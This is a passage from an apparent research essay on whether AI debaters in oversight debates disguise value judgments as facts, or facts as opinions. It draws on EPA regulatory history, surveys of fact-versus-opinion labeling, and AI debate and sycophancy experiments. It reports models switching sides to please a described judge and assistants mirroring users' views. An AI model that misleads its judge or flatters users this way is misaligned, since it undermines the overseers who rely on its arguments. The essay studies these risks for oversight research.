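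Wagner's clearest case is the ozone standard that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set in 1979. The agency's scientists could not agree on a number, and the evidence was consistent with any limit from 0.08 to 0.25 parts per million. Douglas Costle, the agency's head, chose 0.12 as a compromise between public health and the White House's worries about the economy. The official explanation contained fifteen pages of scientific justification and four sentences on the economic effects. Costle later told an interviewer that the choice "was a value judgment."

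The agency had good reason not to say so at the time, because it read the Clean Air Act as forbidding it to consider costs when setting such standards. A federal appeals court confirmed this reading in 1980, and the next year it upheld the ozone standard, finding that the agency had considered the relevant studies rationally. *The Reverse Science Charade* (Conrad 2003) describes the general pattern that Wagner found. Courts had overturned rules that agencies openly justified as policy, so the agencies learned to present their decisions as expert analysis, to which judges defer. Agencies could learn this without planning to, by noticing which explanations courts accepted. Training AI debaters on verdicts would similarly reinforce whatever arguments had won.

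Wagner distinguishes cases by how deliberately officials present policy as science. Officials may honestly believe a standard is a technical matter and hand it to their scientists, who then fill the gaps with their own values. In the ozone case, senior officials knew they were making a policy choice and disguised it. In other cases, officials chose the policy first and then looked for studies to support it. She puts the EPA's 1982 decision not to regulate formaldehyde in this group, because the agency's scientific explanation departed from both the prevailing evidence and its own usual assumptions.

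She also cites Mark Rushefsky's comparison of the cancer guidelines that federal agencies issued between 1976 and 1984. The agencies presented each version as science, but the guidelines shifted predictably from one administration to the next. Scientific knowledge also advanced in those years, so the shifts alone don't prove that values shaped the guidelines, but changes that follow elections so closely are hard to attribute to new data.

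### How each direction encourages the other

Conrad accepted Wagner's thesis and argued that the opposite abuse was about as common. In what he called the reverse science charade, agencies or campaigners pass off a fact as a value by exaggerating the limits of science so that they can treat a question as one of policy. Conrad wrote in his own name, but he was a lawyer for the American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's trade association, whose members stood to gain if agencies relaxed their cautious assumptions.

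His main example is chloroform in drinking water. In 1994 the EPA proposed a target of zero, assuming that any dose carries some risk. By 1998 it had reviewed new research and concluded that chloroform causes cancer by damaging cells, which implied a different dose-response curve at low doses. It invited comments on a target of 0.3 milligrams per litre. Later that year it adopted zero after all, saying that the science behind the new approach was well-founded but that it wanted further review before departing from a long-held policy. A federal appeals court struck down the target because the law required the agency to use the best available science.

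The agency did not deny the finding, so this was a milder abuse than calling the finding a matter of opinion. But it used a policy to settle a question that, in Conrad's view, research had largely answered. Wagner had written in 1995 that science could not resolve the choice between such curves, so policy had to. Conrad replied that science now could for some substances. Both may have been right when they wrote, so a correct label can become false as evidence accumulates.

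The two abuses also reinforce each other. Pielke warns that when scientists disguise advocacy as science, people come to see scientific advice "simply as politics" and lose sight of what it can offer. Opponents can then more easily dismiss a sound result. Conrad calls the EPA's 1993 assessment of secondhand smoke a charade because, he says, the agency relaxed its threshold for statistical significance to support a decision it had already made. Secondhand smoke does cause cancer, but if the agency did relax the threshold for that reason, it gave critics a legitimate complaint about procedure to use against a true conclusion.

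In Adler's account of the climate debate, some opponents of emission cuts stress scientific uncertainty when they really object to the cost. Supporters of cuts become afraid to admit any uncertainty because they know opponents will use it against them. They then claim more certainty than they have, which gives opponents another reason to call their science political.

The evidence for this cycle is mostly anecdotal. *Values in environmental research* (Elliott, McCright and colleagues, 2017) cites surveys that give it some support. In them, American conservatives' distrust of climate findings seemed to stem partly from a suspicion that liberal values had influenced the scientists. But people could suspect this even if no scientist had given them reason to.

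Adler faults Pielke for writing as though scientists' choices were the main cause of advocacy presented as science. Some laws, such as the Clean Air Act, make regulation automatic once an agency finds that a pollutant endangers health, so anyone who opposes the regulation has to dispute the finding.

### The critics' case and Pielke's replies

Reviewers of *The Honest Broker* doubted that real advice could be sorted into Pielke's roles. Pielke had accused the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, of stealth issue advocacy, and had recommended broad committees as a safeguard against such advocacy. In *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, Bruce Smith pointed out that the IPCC is such a committee. He asked whether it was an honest broker that sometimes slipped into advocacy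 or an institution that played several roles at once, and found nothing in Pielke's framework to settle the question. He compared the honest broker, an adviser with no agenda and no prior values, to a unicorn.

The review in *American Scientist* attacked the distinction between tornado and abortion politics on the grounds that research keeps moving questions from one side to the other. For instance, people once treated the use of fossil fuels as a matter of lifestyle, and knowledge of climate change has since altered how they judge it. This is true, but the new judgment still depends on a bridge premise, that one shouldn't seriously harm others. Most people already held that premise, and the research showed that it applied to burning coal and oil.

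The same reviewer made a more damaging point, similar to Alexandrova's about measurement. An adviser who offers a neutral menu of options may have unknowingly inherited values from the research behind it. In the speed-limit case, a table of deaths and hours would look like honest brokering even if it left out children who no longer dare to cross the street.

Widening the choice is not always helpful, either. The reviewer cites Britain's Warnock report of 1984, which proposed allowing researchers to experiment on human embryos only up to the fourteenth day. By narrowing the options, the committee gave people who disagreed deeply a rule they could accept. Pielke's framework could accommodate this if the committee presented the fourteen-day limit as a compromise. The proposal would count as stealth advocacy only if the committee claimed that biology determined the limit.

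Dotson doubts that even candid advocates can escape the charge of politicizing science, since opponents invariably make it against scientists who lobby, protest or write editorials. They can do so without rebutting the evidence, which makes the charge useful to anyone who faces an inconvenient finding. Even a careful critic can easily make it without identifying a hidden premise, as Pielke did when he attacked Lubchenco. Dotson prefers the political scientist Charles Lindblom's idea of the "thoughtful partisan", who admits to serving particular interests and uses expertise to look for agreements with the other side.

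Pielke concedes some of this in his newsletter series. He calls the roles ideal types, doubts that a pure scientist exists, and says that any one person will find it very hard to be an honest broker because everyone has biases. He thinks the job is best left to committees with recognized authority, and he cares about the commitment to clarify what people could do rather than the adviser's personal purity. This answers the remark about unicorns, but he does not explain how to tell when a committee such as the IPCC starts to advocate, and he says little about values built into the measurements. His definition of stealth advocacy survives these objections better than his sorting of advisers does, because one can still ask of any speaker whether a given conclusion needs a value premise and whether the speaker stated it.

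### What candour costs a scientist

Experts would have little reason to hide their values if audiences rewarded them for being open. Pelley (2014), in *Science and Policy*, reported on a commentary that urged researchers to declare their values for the sake of public trust. Two sets of experiments from 2017 suggest that the effect on trust depends heavily on what the scientist discloses and to whom.

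John Kotcher and colleagues tested whether open advocacy hurts a scientist's credibility. In the summer of 2014, they had more than 1,200 American adults read a short biography of an invented climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts, according to one of the researchers in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests* reports that the posts showed six different levels of advocacy. Wilson lost no credibility when he discussed policy options or urged people to act. People trusted him less only when he took a position on building new nuclear power plants, according to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*. The penalty seems to have come more from the controversial position than from advocacy itself.

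Elliott and colleagues tested how disclosing values affects trust in a scientist. They showed 494 American adults a slide from a talk by a fictional scientist, Dr. Riley Spence, about bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics whose health effects were in dispute. Spence concluded either that it harms people or that it does not. He also said that he valued economic growth, said that he valued public health, or mentioned no values. On a seven-point scale of trust, participants rated him 0.89 points lower when he mentioned economic growth and 0.46 points lower when he mentioned public health than when he mentioned no values.

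The scientist could lose trust even among participants who held the same values as he did. When participants who favoured public health read that he did too, and that he had found the chemical harmful, their trust was 0.92 points lower than when he mentioned no values. Participants who favoured growth reacted similarly when he valued growth and found no harm. But trust did not fall significantly when his conclusion went against the values he and the participants held. Participants apparently suspected bias when his conclusion matched his values.

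In a second experiment, with 482 new participants, Spence recommended stronger or weaker regulation instead of describing the science. This time, disclosing a value that participants shared made no statistically significant difference to their trust, though some groups had fewer than 80 people, too few to rule out a modest drop. Disclosing a value they didn't share could lower trust. When Spence recommended weaker regulation, participants who favoured public health trusted Spence 1.96 points less if Spence disclosed valuing growth than if Spence disclosed no values. Disclosure did not significantly raise trust in any group in either experiment.

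Elliott and colleagues called their results exploratory. They studied one chemical and recruited participants through an online job site, so the sample was younger, more educated and more liberal than the country's population. Still, both the disclosure experiments and Kotcher's suggest that being open about values damages an adviser's credibility most when the audience is likely to disagree, which is also when the adviser has most to gain by hiding them.

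Elliott and colleagues compared something like *a* in the earlier calculation, the result when a value goes unnoticed, with *b*, the result when the speaker states it. They did not measure *c*, the result when someone exposes a hidden value. If trust collapses after exposure, hiding the value could still be the worse choice.

### From advisers to debaters

The experience of regulatory agencies applies to AI debaters mainly because the incentives are similar. Agencies benefit from making value choices look technical when courts defer to their science but overturn their policy decisions, and debaters benefit from doing the same when a judge model requires evidence for every premise. A debater with an assigned side is also always like an official who chose the policy before reading the studies.

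A stealth issue advocate hides the fact of being an advocate, but the judge in a debate already knows that one debater has to argue for 30 and the other for 50, so telling her that a debater is biased adds nothing. Debaters can hide only their premises. This ought to make accusations more disciplined than in politics, because a debater who objects must point to a sentence instead of speculating about motives, as Pielke did with Lubchenco.

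It also leaves unclear whether the trust experiments apply to debate. Spence lost trust when his conclusion matched his declared values. A debater's conclusion always matches its side, and the judge expects this, so she may not penalize the debater for stating a value openly. Or she may still prefer the debater whose case appears to rest on evidence alone. An experiment to test this would have to vary whether debaters disclose their values, while telling judges that the sides were assigned.

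Human advocates often have a reputation to protect. Smith recalls asking two senior staff members of a congressional science committee, one Republican and one Democrat, whom they would consult first for scientific advice. Both named their favourite lobbyist. They said that lobbyists gave them a fair account of both sides because misleading them would ruin a lobbyist. An AI debater doesn't have this reason to be careful if the judge meets it only once and has no record of its earlier arguments.

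Wagner (2005), in *The Perils of Relying on Interested Parties to Evaluate Scientific Quality*, warned that letting interest groups fight over the quality of science would further blur the line between scientific and policy judgments, partly because the courts and agencies presiding over these disputes sometimes lack the scientific competence to decide well. AI debates are designed for a judge who is less expert than the debaters. Giving the debaters equal ability and time, which interest groups rarely have, would not by itself make the judge any better at telling a finding from a policy choice.

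A debater can't be an honest broker, because it wins by narrowing the judge's choice to its own answer. It would undermine its own case by volunteering that a limit of 40, or of 30 near schools only, might suit her better. Pielke's exception for advocates who together cover all the options doesn't apply to a debate that allows only two answers. Only whoever writes the question and the rules, or a third party with no stake in the verdict, can widen the choice. The third party could be a separate AI agent rewarded for setting out the alternatives.

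## How well do people tell statements of fact from statements of value?

Relabeling a claim helps a debater only if the judge misses it often enough. Nobody appears to have measured how often human judges catch it in a debate between AI systems, but political scientists have given thousands of people the simpler task of labeling single sentences as statements of fact or statements of opinion. In these surveys, an "opinion" is a statement that depends on the speaker's values and beliefs, which roughly matches a value claim.

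### Sorting single sentences

Mitchell, Gottfried and colleagues (2018), in *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News*, surveyed 5,035 American adults for the Pew Research Center. Each respondent labeled five factual statements, such as "President Barack Obama was born in the United States", and five opinion statements, such as "Abortion should be legal in most cases". Two more statements fell somewhere in between. The researchers tested several wordings and chose one that reminded people that a factual statement could be inaccurate and that they might agree with an opinion. Without the reminder, respondents might have treated the task as a quiz or as an invitation to give their own views.

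Only 26% labeled all five factual statements correctly, and 35% did so for the five opinion statements. Most respondents labeled at least three correctly in each set (72% and 78%). Someone who flipped a coin would get at least three right half the time and all five right about 3% of the time, so respondents did better than guessing. More politically aware respondents did better, but even in the most aware group, only 36% labeled all the factual statements correctly and 44% labeled all the opinion statements correctly.

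In March 2019, Mettler and Mondak gave 2,500 Americans ten of the statements from the Pew survey, plus two new ones. On average, respondents labeled 59.9% of the twelve correctly, while guessing would produce 50%. On the ten shared statements they averaged 64.6%, compared with 69.3% in the Pew survey. Nearly half (45.7%) got six or fewer of the twelve right, which is no better than chance.

For comparison, if everyone had guessed, about 61% would have scored six or less and 39% would have scored higher. The respondents as a group therefore knew something, but some of those who scored seven or eight probably knew little. Only 122 of the 2,440 people in the analysis labeled all twelve statements correctly.

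The hardest statement to classify was "The Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old". It is false, but only 26% labeled it a factual claim, which it is because evidence can refute it. Mettler and Mondak suspect that many of the others thought something like "people who believe that are wrong, but they're entitled to their opinion". This was the only false factual statement in either survey's main set, and it touches on religion, so it can't show how people label false claims in general. If people also label ordinary false statistics as opinions, this would weaken debate's main defence against lying, because a judge who takes a false figure for an opinion may see nothing to refute.

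Mettler and Mondak give a hypothetical example in which one person says that unemployment is 10.5%, and another shows official data putting it at 3.7%. The first person then proposes that they agree to disagree, instead of accepting the correction.

### What people seem to mean by "factual"

After people labeled each statement, Mitchell and colleagues asked those who had called it factual whether they thought it was accurate, and those who had called it an opinion whether they agreed with it. Most people who mistook an opinion for a factual statement also thought it was accurate. The share was 92% for "Democracy is the greatest form of government" and at least 80% for each of the five opinions. People who mistook a factual statement for an opinion usually disagreed with it. Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid together make up the largest part of the US federal budget, but 82% of the people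 who labeled this an opinion disagreed with it.

Many respondents, then, seem to have used "factual" to mean roughly "true" and "opinion" to mean roughly "I doubt it". A judge with this habit who mistook a bridge premise for a finding would probably also accept it as true. But the survey can't show whether people believe a statement because they consider it factual, or call it factual because they already believe it. In the second case, a debater gains nothing by labelling a premise factual. To test whether the label changes what judges believe, researchers would have to present the same premise to different judges under different labels.

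In a separate part of the Pew survey, respondents saw eight new statements, some of them attributed to Fox News, *The New York Times* or *USA Today*. The attribution affected how people labeled the statements in only one case. When factual statements were attributed to Fox News, Republicans labeled them correctly 77% of the time and Democrats 69%.

### Errors that favour one's own side

Respondents were more likely to call a statement factual if it suited their party. In the Pew survey, 89% of Democrats but only 63% of Republicans recognized the statement about Obama's birthplace as factual. Half of Republicans, and 19% of Democrats, mistook the opinion that immigrants in the country illegally are "a very big problem" for a factual statement. Democrats were more likely to make this mistake about the claim that raising the minimum wage to $15 is essential for the health of the economy (37%,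 compared with 17% of Republicans).

Mettler and Mondak tried to separate this kind of error from plain confusion. They classed six of their statements as convenient for Democrats and six as convenient for Republicans, with three facts and three opinions in each group. An answer favoured a respondent's party if she called a statement convenient for that party factual, or a statement convenient for the other party an opinion. Someone who labelled everything correctly would give six answers that favoured her party and six that didn't. They counted any surplus in her party's favour as partisan error.

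They measured accuracy similarly, by subtracting wrong answers from right ones and dividing by the total. Nine right and three wrong, for example, gives (9 − 3)/12, or 50%. By this measure, average accuracy was 26.9% and partisan error was 28.5%. They call the remaining 44.6% unbiased error, and most of it was probably guesswork.

People made fewer unbiased errors if they knew more about civics and current events, had more education or had higher cognitive ability. Partisan error hardly changed with any of these, though it rose slightly with both kinds of knowledge. The polarization mentioned earlier did predict partisan error, and the effect was stronger among Republicans. The researchers measured polarization by asking how warmly respondents felt towards four leading politicians on each side.

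Choosing educated judges may not solve the problem. They would probably mislabel facts and values less often in general, but they might be just as ready as other people to accept a false label that suited them.

### Whether respondents mean what they answer

People sometimes answer survey questions to show support for their side, which researchers call expressive responding. For example, a Republican may call a statement about where Obama was born an opinion because he dislikes Obama, even though he knows that records could settle it. Graham and Yair tested how much of the partisan gap this explains in *Less Partisan but No More Competent*.

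Graham and Yair compare the problem to rating a restaurant with excellent food and terrible service. A diner who is asked only about the food may mark it down because the form has no other place to complain about the service. Asking about the service first makes the food rating more reliable. They tested this idea in four online experiments with 10,614 respondents in all, two in the United States in 2021 and two in Israel in 2022. A control group only labeled the statements. The other respondents first said whether they agreed with a statement or thought it accurate, and then labeled it.

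The extra question narrowed the gap between political opponents in all four experiments, and the reduction was statistically significant in three. Graham and Yair estimate that expressive responding inflates the gap by 50–60% in the United States and about 30% in Israel. At the American rate, a sincere difference of 10 percentage points would appear as 15 or 16 in an ordinary survey.

Graham and Yair had also expected the labels to become more accurate, but they found no significant improvement, and in Israel accuracy sometimes fell. They think the extra question removed two kinds of insincere answer. The first kind hides knowledge. The Republican who knew the right label but withheld it now gives it, so accuracy rises. The second kind hides ignorance. A Democrat who can't tell the two categories apart may call the Obama statement factual simply because she agrees with it, and so be right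 by accident. Once she has said that she agrees, she has to think about the label itself and may get it wrong.

The two can cancel out, as in this invented example. Suppose 60 of 100 Republicans and 90 of 100 Democrats label the Obama statement factual. With the extra question, ten Republicans who had withheld the right label give it, and ten Democrats who had been right by accident switch to "opinion". The totals become 70 and 80, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to 10, but 150 of the 200 people are right in both cases.

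Part of the partisan error that Mettler and Mondak measured may come from people answering to show support for their party, though Graham and Yair note that other studies have found no such expressive responding on politically sensitive questions. When Graham and Yair removed much of it, respondents were still no better at classifying statements. This undercuts the hopeful reading of the earlier surveys, that people know the difference but choose not to show it. A debate judge could record her own view before she considers any label, but this evidence suggests that the step would make her labels less one-sided without making more of them correct.

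### Calling an issue moral when the facts are unwelcome

In the surveys, people labeled statements that someone else had chosen, and nothing was at stake. Friesen, Campbell and Kay (2015), in *The psychological advantage of unfalsifiability*, came closer to a debate, where new evidence arrives and one side doesn't like it. In the last of their four experiments, 174 people who supported or opposed same-sex marriage read supposed findings on the matter. The findings concerned children raised by same-sex couples, according to Fradera (2015) in *When our beliefs are threatened by facts, we turn to unfalsifiable justifications*. Some participants read that these children did well and others that they had troubled lives, so the evidence either supported or undermined a participant's position.

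Participants then rated how far the issue was a matter of fact or of moral opinion. Among both supporters and opponents, those who had read unwelcome findings leaned more towards moral opinion than those who had read welcome ones. The same finding was welcome to one camp and unwelcome to the other, so its content can't explain the difference, which depended on whether the evidence supported the participant's view.

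This is the most direct evidence that people pass off facts as values when it helps them, but participants rated the issue as a whole, which contains both. How children fare is a factual question, while whether two men or two women should be allowed to marry depends largely on values. A participant who turned to moral opinion may therefore have described the issue better, though for a bad reason, while one who was pleased with the findings treated them as settling more than they could. The experiment shows motivated labeling in general. To show specifically that people pass off facts as values, it would have needed participants to rate the finding about the children separately.

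An earlier experiment in the same series suggests why a debater might want to present an issue as one that evidence can't settle. The researchers told some American adults that anyone could look up online how President Obama was doing on matters such as job creation. According to Friesen, these people rated him less extremely, with his opponents softening their criticism and his supporters toning down their praise a little. If people become more moderate when they think their views can be checked, a debater who persuades a judge that no check is possible may leave her freer to follow her existing sympathies.

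Friesen sees the same pattern in the argument over the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law. Opponents first predicted that the law would not reduce the number of uninsured people and that premiums would soar. When the data seemed to contradict such predictions, he suggests, they turned to objections such as "We shouldn't use other people's money on health insurance." This objection is open advocacy, and the speaker may have believed it all along. But a speaker who claimed that the number of uninsured people had been a matter of philosophy would be relabeling a fact as a value.

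### Why corrections miss mixed statements

Fact-checkers do much the same work as an opponent in a debate. Mondak told the Illinois News Bureau that fact-checking won't be a productive answer to misinformation if people have trouble telling factual claims from opinions. In 2021, two Northwestern University researchers tested a version of this concern using messages about gun policy.

In an experiment with 152 participants, a fact-check worked less well when the message it corrected mixed factual claims with opinions. A second experiment, with 561 participants, found the same effect, and also found that how well the correction worked depended on how well people could tell factual claims from opinions. A third, with 389 participants, suggested that the underlying cause was motivated reasoning: people who were able to identify the factual claims failed to do so when it suited them.

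The last result fits better with people hiding what they know than with people not knowing, so it is in slight tension with Graham and Yair's finding that more sincere answers were no more accurate. Both could be right if some people can't tell facts from values and others can but stop doing so when a correction is unwelcome. Training might help the first group but not the second, which already has the skill.

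Some of the Northwestern participants did a sorting exercise, and half of those were told how well they had done. The feedback made no detectable difference to how accurate they thought the message was or how credible they found the speaker. A single round of feedback is a weak test, and the estimates were imprecise, but the result doesn't support the idea that judges will improve just from having their labels graded.

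Statements that mix fact and value are common in debates about policy. Suppose the supporter of the lower speed limit says, "It is reckless to keep a limit that kills 40 people a year," and the opponent shows that the figure is 4. The judge may accept the correction and still feel that the sentence was basically right, because the correction didn't address the word "reckless". Or she may treat the whole sentence as an expression of outrage rather than a factual claim that could be wrong. Either way, the false number damages the supporter's case less than it would have on its own.

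### What a human judge might catch

On average, 61% of respondents recognized Mettler and Mondak's six opinion statements as opinions, and 59% recognized the six factual statements as factual. These rates can be roughly compared with the thresholds calculated earlier for the speed-limit debate. If judges caught false labels at the same rates, a debater would lose slightly by passing off a value as a fact, because 61% is just above the 57% threshold, but would gain by passing off a fact as a value, because 59% is below the 75% threshold.

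This comparison is shaky because the thresholds came from invented numbers and the survey rates include lucky guesses. If everyone who doesn't know the answer flips a coin, a 61% success rate means that only about 23% knew. A judge who is guessing has no reason to penalize a debater for mislabeling a statement. Under that assumption, relabeling would help debaters both when they present values as facts and when they present facts as values.

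Averages also leave out differences between judges. Among Republicans in the Pew survey, 49% recognized the statement about illegal immigration as an opinion, compared with 81% of Democrats. These figures fall on either side of the 57% threshold, so the same false label could help a debater with one judge and hurt it with another. A debater that could infer a judge's politics would do best to present the values she already holds as findings and dismiss the findings she dislikes as values, since she would have her own reasons to accept both labels.

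In the speed-limit case, a judge who has small children and wants slower traffic would be the easiest to convince that the evidence settles the matter. A judge who drives for a living might readily agree that the projected number of deaths is a matter of opinion. These predictions are extrapolated from party politics, and people may feel less loyalty to a speed limit than to a president.

### What the surveys leave out

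Respondents saw one sentence at a time, whereas a debate judge sees each premise alongside others. This might make a missing bridge premise easier to spot, since the judge can see which premises support the conclusion. But the gap might also be harder to notice, because a long argument full of sound statistics gives the impression that every step has support.

The surveys also made respondents choose one of two labels, so nobody could answer "both". When Mitchell and colleagues included two borderline statements, 52% of respondents called both opinions and only 11% called both factual. One was "Voter fraud across the U.S. has undermined the results of our elections", which people can partly check by counting fraudulent votes. Judges with the same tendency would dismiss the factual part of a mixed claim along with the rest.

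Some answers marked as errors are also defensible, because borderline statements are hard to classify in any test. "Government is almost always wasteful and inefficient" counts as an opinion in both surveys, though economists do measure inefficiency. Mettler and Mondak concede that one of their factual statements, that the Islamic State had lost "a significant portion" of its territory, is borderline. They kept it partly because nearly everyone who labeled the other eleven statements correctly also called it factual. This is weak support, because those respondents were selected for agreeing with the researchers' labels.

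The participants were members of the public with no training for the task, and most of the statements concerned well-known partisan disputes. An experienced judge on an unfamiliar technical question might do better because she favored no side, or worse because she didn't know what evidence could show.

The largest difference is that no opponent objected. An objection might be enough for people who can tell facts from values and only need a reminder. But it would come from a party with an interest in the verdict, and the Northwestern experiments suggest that people resist a correction when they dislike its implications.

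## What have experiments with AI debaters and judges found?

No published study appears to have measured how often AI debaters relabel premises or how often judges notice. Unlike the surveys, debate experiments include an opponent who can object, and some involve moral questions or judges with strong views. But the researchers were studying other things, so their results are only indirect evidence about relabeling.

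### Debaters that choose their side to suit the judge

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* reports the experiment closest to this subject, because its questions had no correct answers. The experiment tested whether a model argues better for a position it already holds. The researchers collected 300 questions, most of them moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction. They put each question to four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) five times, and then again in different words. They dropped every question on which rewording changed any model's answer, which left 145. They treated a model's usual answer to each remaining question as its prior belief.

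Before some of the debates, the researchers let a model choose its side. They told it to convince the judge, and described a judge whose character conflicted with the model's belief. For example, a model that put duty ahead of retribution was told the judge was a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice. All four models switched sides much more often with such a description than without one.

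The real judge was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had instructions to be objective and did not play the character. The researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, where a player rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the time. All four debaters rated higher when they argued for their prior beliefs. Yet when another model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments, it preferred those that went against the debater's belief. It judged them clearer and more relevant, and they tended to include more evidence and examples.

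The judge's own opinions may explain both of these findings, even though they look contradictory. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave the same answer to a question in about 85% of its verdicts, whichever models were debating, and the researchers suspected that its prior beliefs played a large part. One question was whether a personal trainer should claim certifications he doesn't have. The debaters' prior answer was no, and the judge probably agreed. If the judge often shared the debaters' prior beliefs, a model arguing for its own belief would often be on the side the judge already favoured and could win with weaker arguments.

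The choice of sides is the more relevant result for relabeling. If a model gives up its position after reading a short description of the judge, it might also give up an honest label, though the experiment doesn't show that it would. The instructions allowed either side, so a model could switch without breaking a rule or misdescribing a premise. The extra evidence in arguments against a model's belief is also ambiguous. It may have been relevant, or it may have made a dispute about values look like one about facts. GPT-5-chat compared how well the arguments used evidence, but didn't assess whether evidence could settle the point.

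Researchers might be able to answer this from the transcripts. They include 1,740 simultaneous debates, in which both debaters wrote each round without seeing the other's new argument, and every model argued both sides of every question. A side-swap test needs debates like these, but nobody seems to have checked how the debaters labelled their claims as facts or values.

Models adapt to ordinary users as well. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 AI assistants in Brazilian Portuguese on 38 topics, including abortion, a wealth tax and vaccine safety. Another model played a user for five turns. In the direct version, the user asked for the assistant's opinion and kept pressing. In the indirect version, the user argued about the topic without ever asking for an opinion. The researchers repeated each conversation with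 a user who supported the claim, one who opposed it and one who was undecided. If an assistant ended up agreeing with both the supporter and the opponent, the researchers counted it as mirroring the user.

Assistants that avoided direct questions were more willing to engage in the indirect version, where the user argued with them. Llama 4 Maverick refused to engage in 29.8% of the direct conversations, while refusals in the indirect version were close to zero for every model. But most models did not reveal a settled position. The median model mirrored the user on 50% of topics when asked directly and on 79% when the user argued. In the indirect version, Claude Haiku 4.5 mirrored the user on 7.9% of topics and Llama 4 Maverick on 94.7%.

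One exchange that Nogueira and colleagues published comes close to passing off a value as a fact. A user who supported decriminalizing abortion pressed Claude Opus 4.6 to say which system was better. The model first called the topic complex, but by the fourth turn it answered that from a public health perspective, "the evidence favors decriminalization." Someone who thinks a fetus has a right to life could accept all the evidence on unsafe procedures and still oppose decriminalization. The model did name public health as its standard, much as the reader of Lackey's essay specified that a clearcut was bad *for salmon*, but it gave no reason why that standard should decide the question.

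A single exchange can't show how common such sentences are. The study's categories can't either, because the judge model recorded "agree" whether an assistant presented its view as a finding or as a value. Some assistants gave way on vaccines, climate change or evolution when the user argued against the scientific consensus. The categories don't show whether these assistants endorsed a false claim or called the question a matter of perspective, so someone would have to read the replies to find out.

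### Which values appear in AI debates

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Rich, Differently Organized*, looked at the content of debates directly. They took 60 human debates, each on a different topic, from a collection of Chinese competitive debates. Five AI systems then debated the same topics in the same number of turns and at similar length.

One language model picked out the premises in each turn. A second, the value annotator, scored every premise from 0 to 1 on ten types of value from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as security, tradition and achievement. The researchers rescaled each premise's scores to add up to 1, then averaged them over turns and whole debates. They counted a value as present if it had at least 5% of the total. Human debates contained 4.9 of the ten values on average, and AI debates 5.4 to 5.6.

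The AI systems also mixed more values within a turn. Li and colleagues measured this with entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is each value's share. Entropy is zero if a turn appeals to only one value and rises as the shares become more even. Human turns averaged 1.25 and AI turns 1.47 to 1.55. If the logarithm is natural, human turns were as mixed as a turn split evenly among about 3.5 values, and AI turns as mixed as one split evenly among about 4.3 to 4.7. The gap was smaller over whole debates because human debaters also covered many values but concentrated on fewer in each turn.

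Over whole debates, the gap depended on the type of motion:

| Type of motion | Entropy, human debates | Entropy, AI debates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | 1.51 | 1.68 to 1.76 | +0.17 to +0.25 |
| Value | 1.75 | 1.67 to 1.80 | −0.08 to +0.05 |
| Policy | 1.69 | 1.70 to 1.79 | +0.01 to +0.11 |

Human debaters drew on a narrower range of values when the motion was about a fact, while the AI systems' range was about equally wide whatever the motion. This might mean that the AI systems bring values into factual disputes where human debaters would stick to the evidence.

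That may be true, but the study measures which values appear, not whether debaters label them honestly. The annotator was instructed to score the values that a premise expresses, appeals to or presupposes. "Preventing a death is worth more than 100,000 hours of delay" would score on security, and so might "the evidence shows that 30 is the right limit", although only the first speaker states the bridge premise openly. Even the factual claim that the lower limit would prevent 4 deaths could score on security, especially because the annotator saw each premise next to the claim it supported.

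The rescaling also hides how strongly a premise appeals to values. Suppose a statistic scores 0.1 on security, 0.1 on achievement and nothing on the rest. After rescaling, each of the two values has a share of one half, just as if the speaker had appealed passionately to both. This could distort the results most on motions of fact, where many premises may have little to do with values. The annotator also assigned somewhat too many values. In the validation test, it found 91% of the values that human annotators had marked, but they had not marked about a quarter of the values it assigned.

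Nobody rewarded these systems for winning, either. The prompt asked only for the next speech on an assigned side, so the results show how the systems argue without training to win, which might make relabeling worse. When 120 judges from university debate teams rated the debates without knowing who had produced them, they gave GPT-5.4 6.0 out of 7 for the clarity of its values and the human debaters 5.8, but found the human debates more focused. These ratings don't show how honest the labels were, because a debater can appeal clearly to safety and still claim that science has settled the matter.

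### Judges with strong views of their own

The best evidence that debate can help a biased judge comes from factual questions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics judged 121 claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. In debates, two copies of GPT-4o with access to sources argued for opposite answers, and the judge could question them. In consultancies, a single copy argued for an assigned answer, which was right about half the time.

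Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies. Mainstream judges were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Among skeptics, debate's advantage was only 4.7 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.2), since their accuracy improved under both arrangements.

Hearing from an opposing debater seems to have protected judges from bad advice. Only 49.3% of judges who started with the right answer kept it after a consultant argued for a false one. Mainstream judges went from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies but only 8.6% of debates.

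This protection may not extend to relabeling. The researchers chose claims that reliable sources could verify, so debaters had little opportunity to pass off a value as a fact. Debaters could have dismissed a finding as a matter of opinion, but nobody looked for this. The researchers had two language models check the transcripts for persuasion strategies. Both models found that debaters used conflicting evidence in about two thirds of the debates and attacked inconsistencies or fallacies in 7–8%. Adding relabeling to the strategies checked would be an inexpensive way to start measuring it.

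*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* comes from many of the same researchers as the experiment on moral dilemmas, but it used less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the human judges began with a false general belief about the topic. Among these judges, accuracy on the specific question rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate (p = 0.028), while consultancy produced no improvement. The gain is substantial, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% they could expect from guessing.

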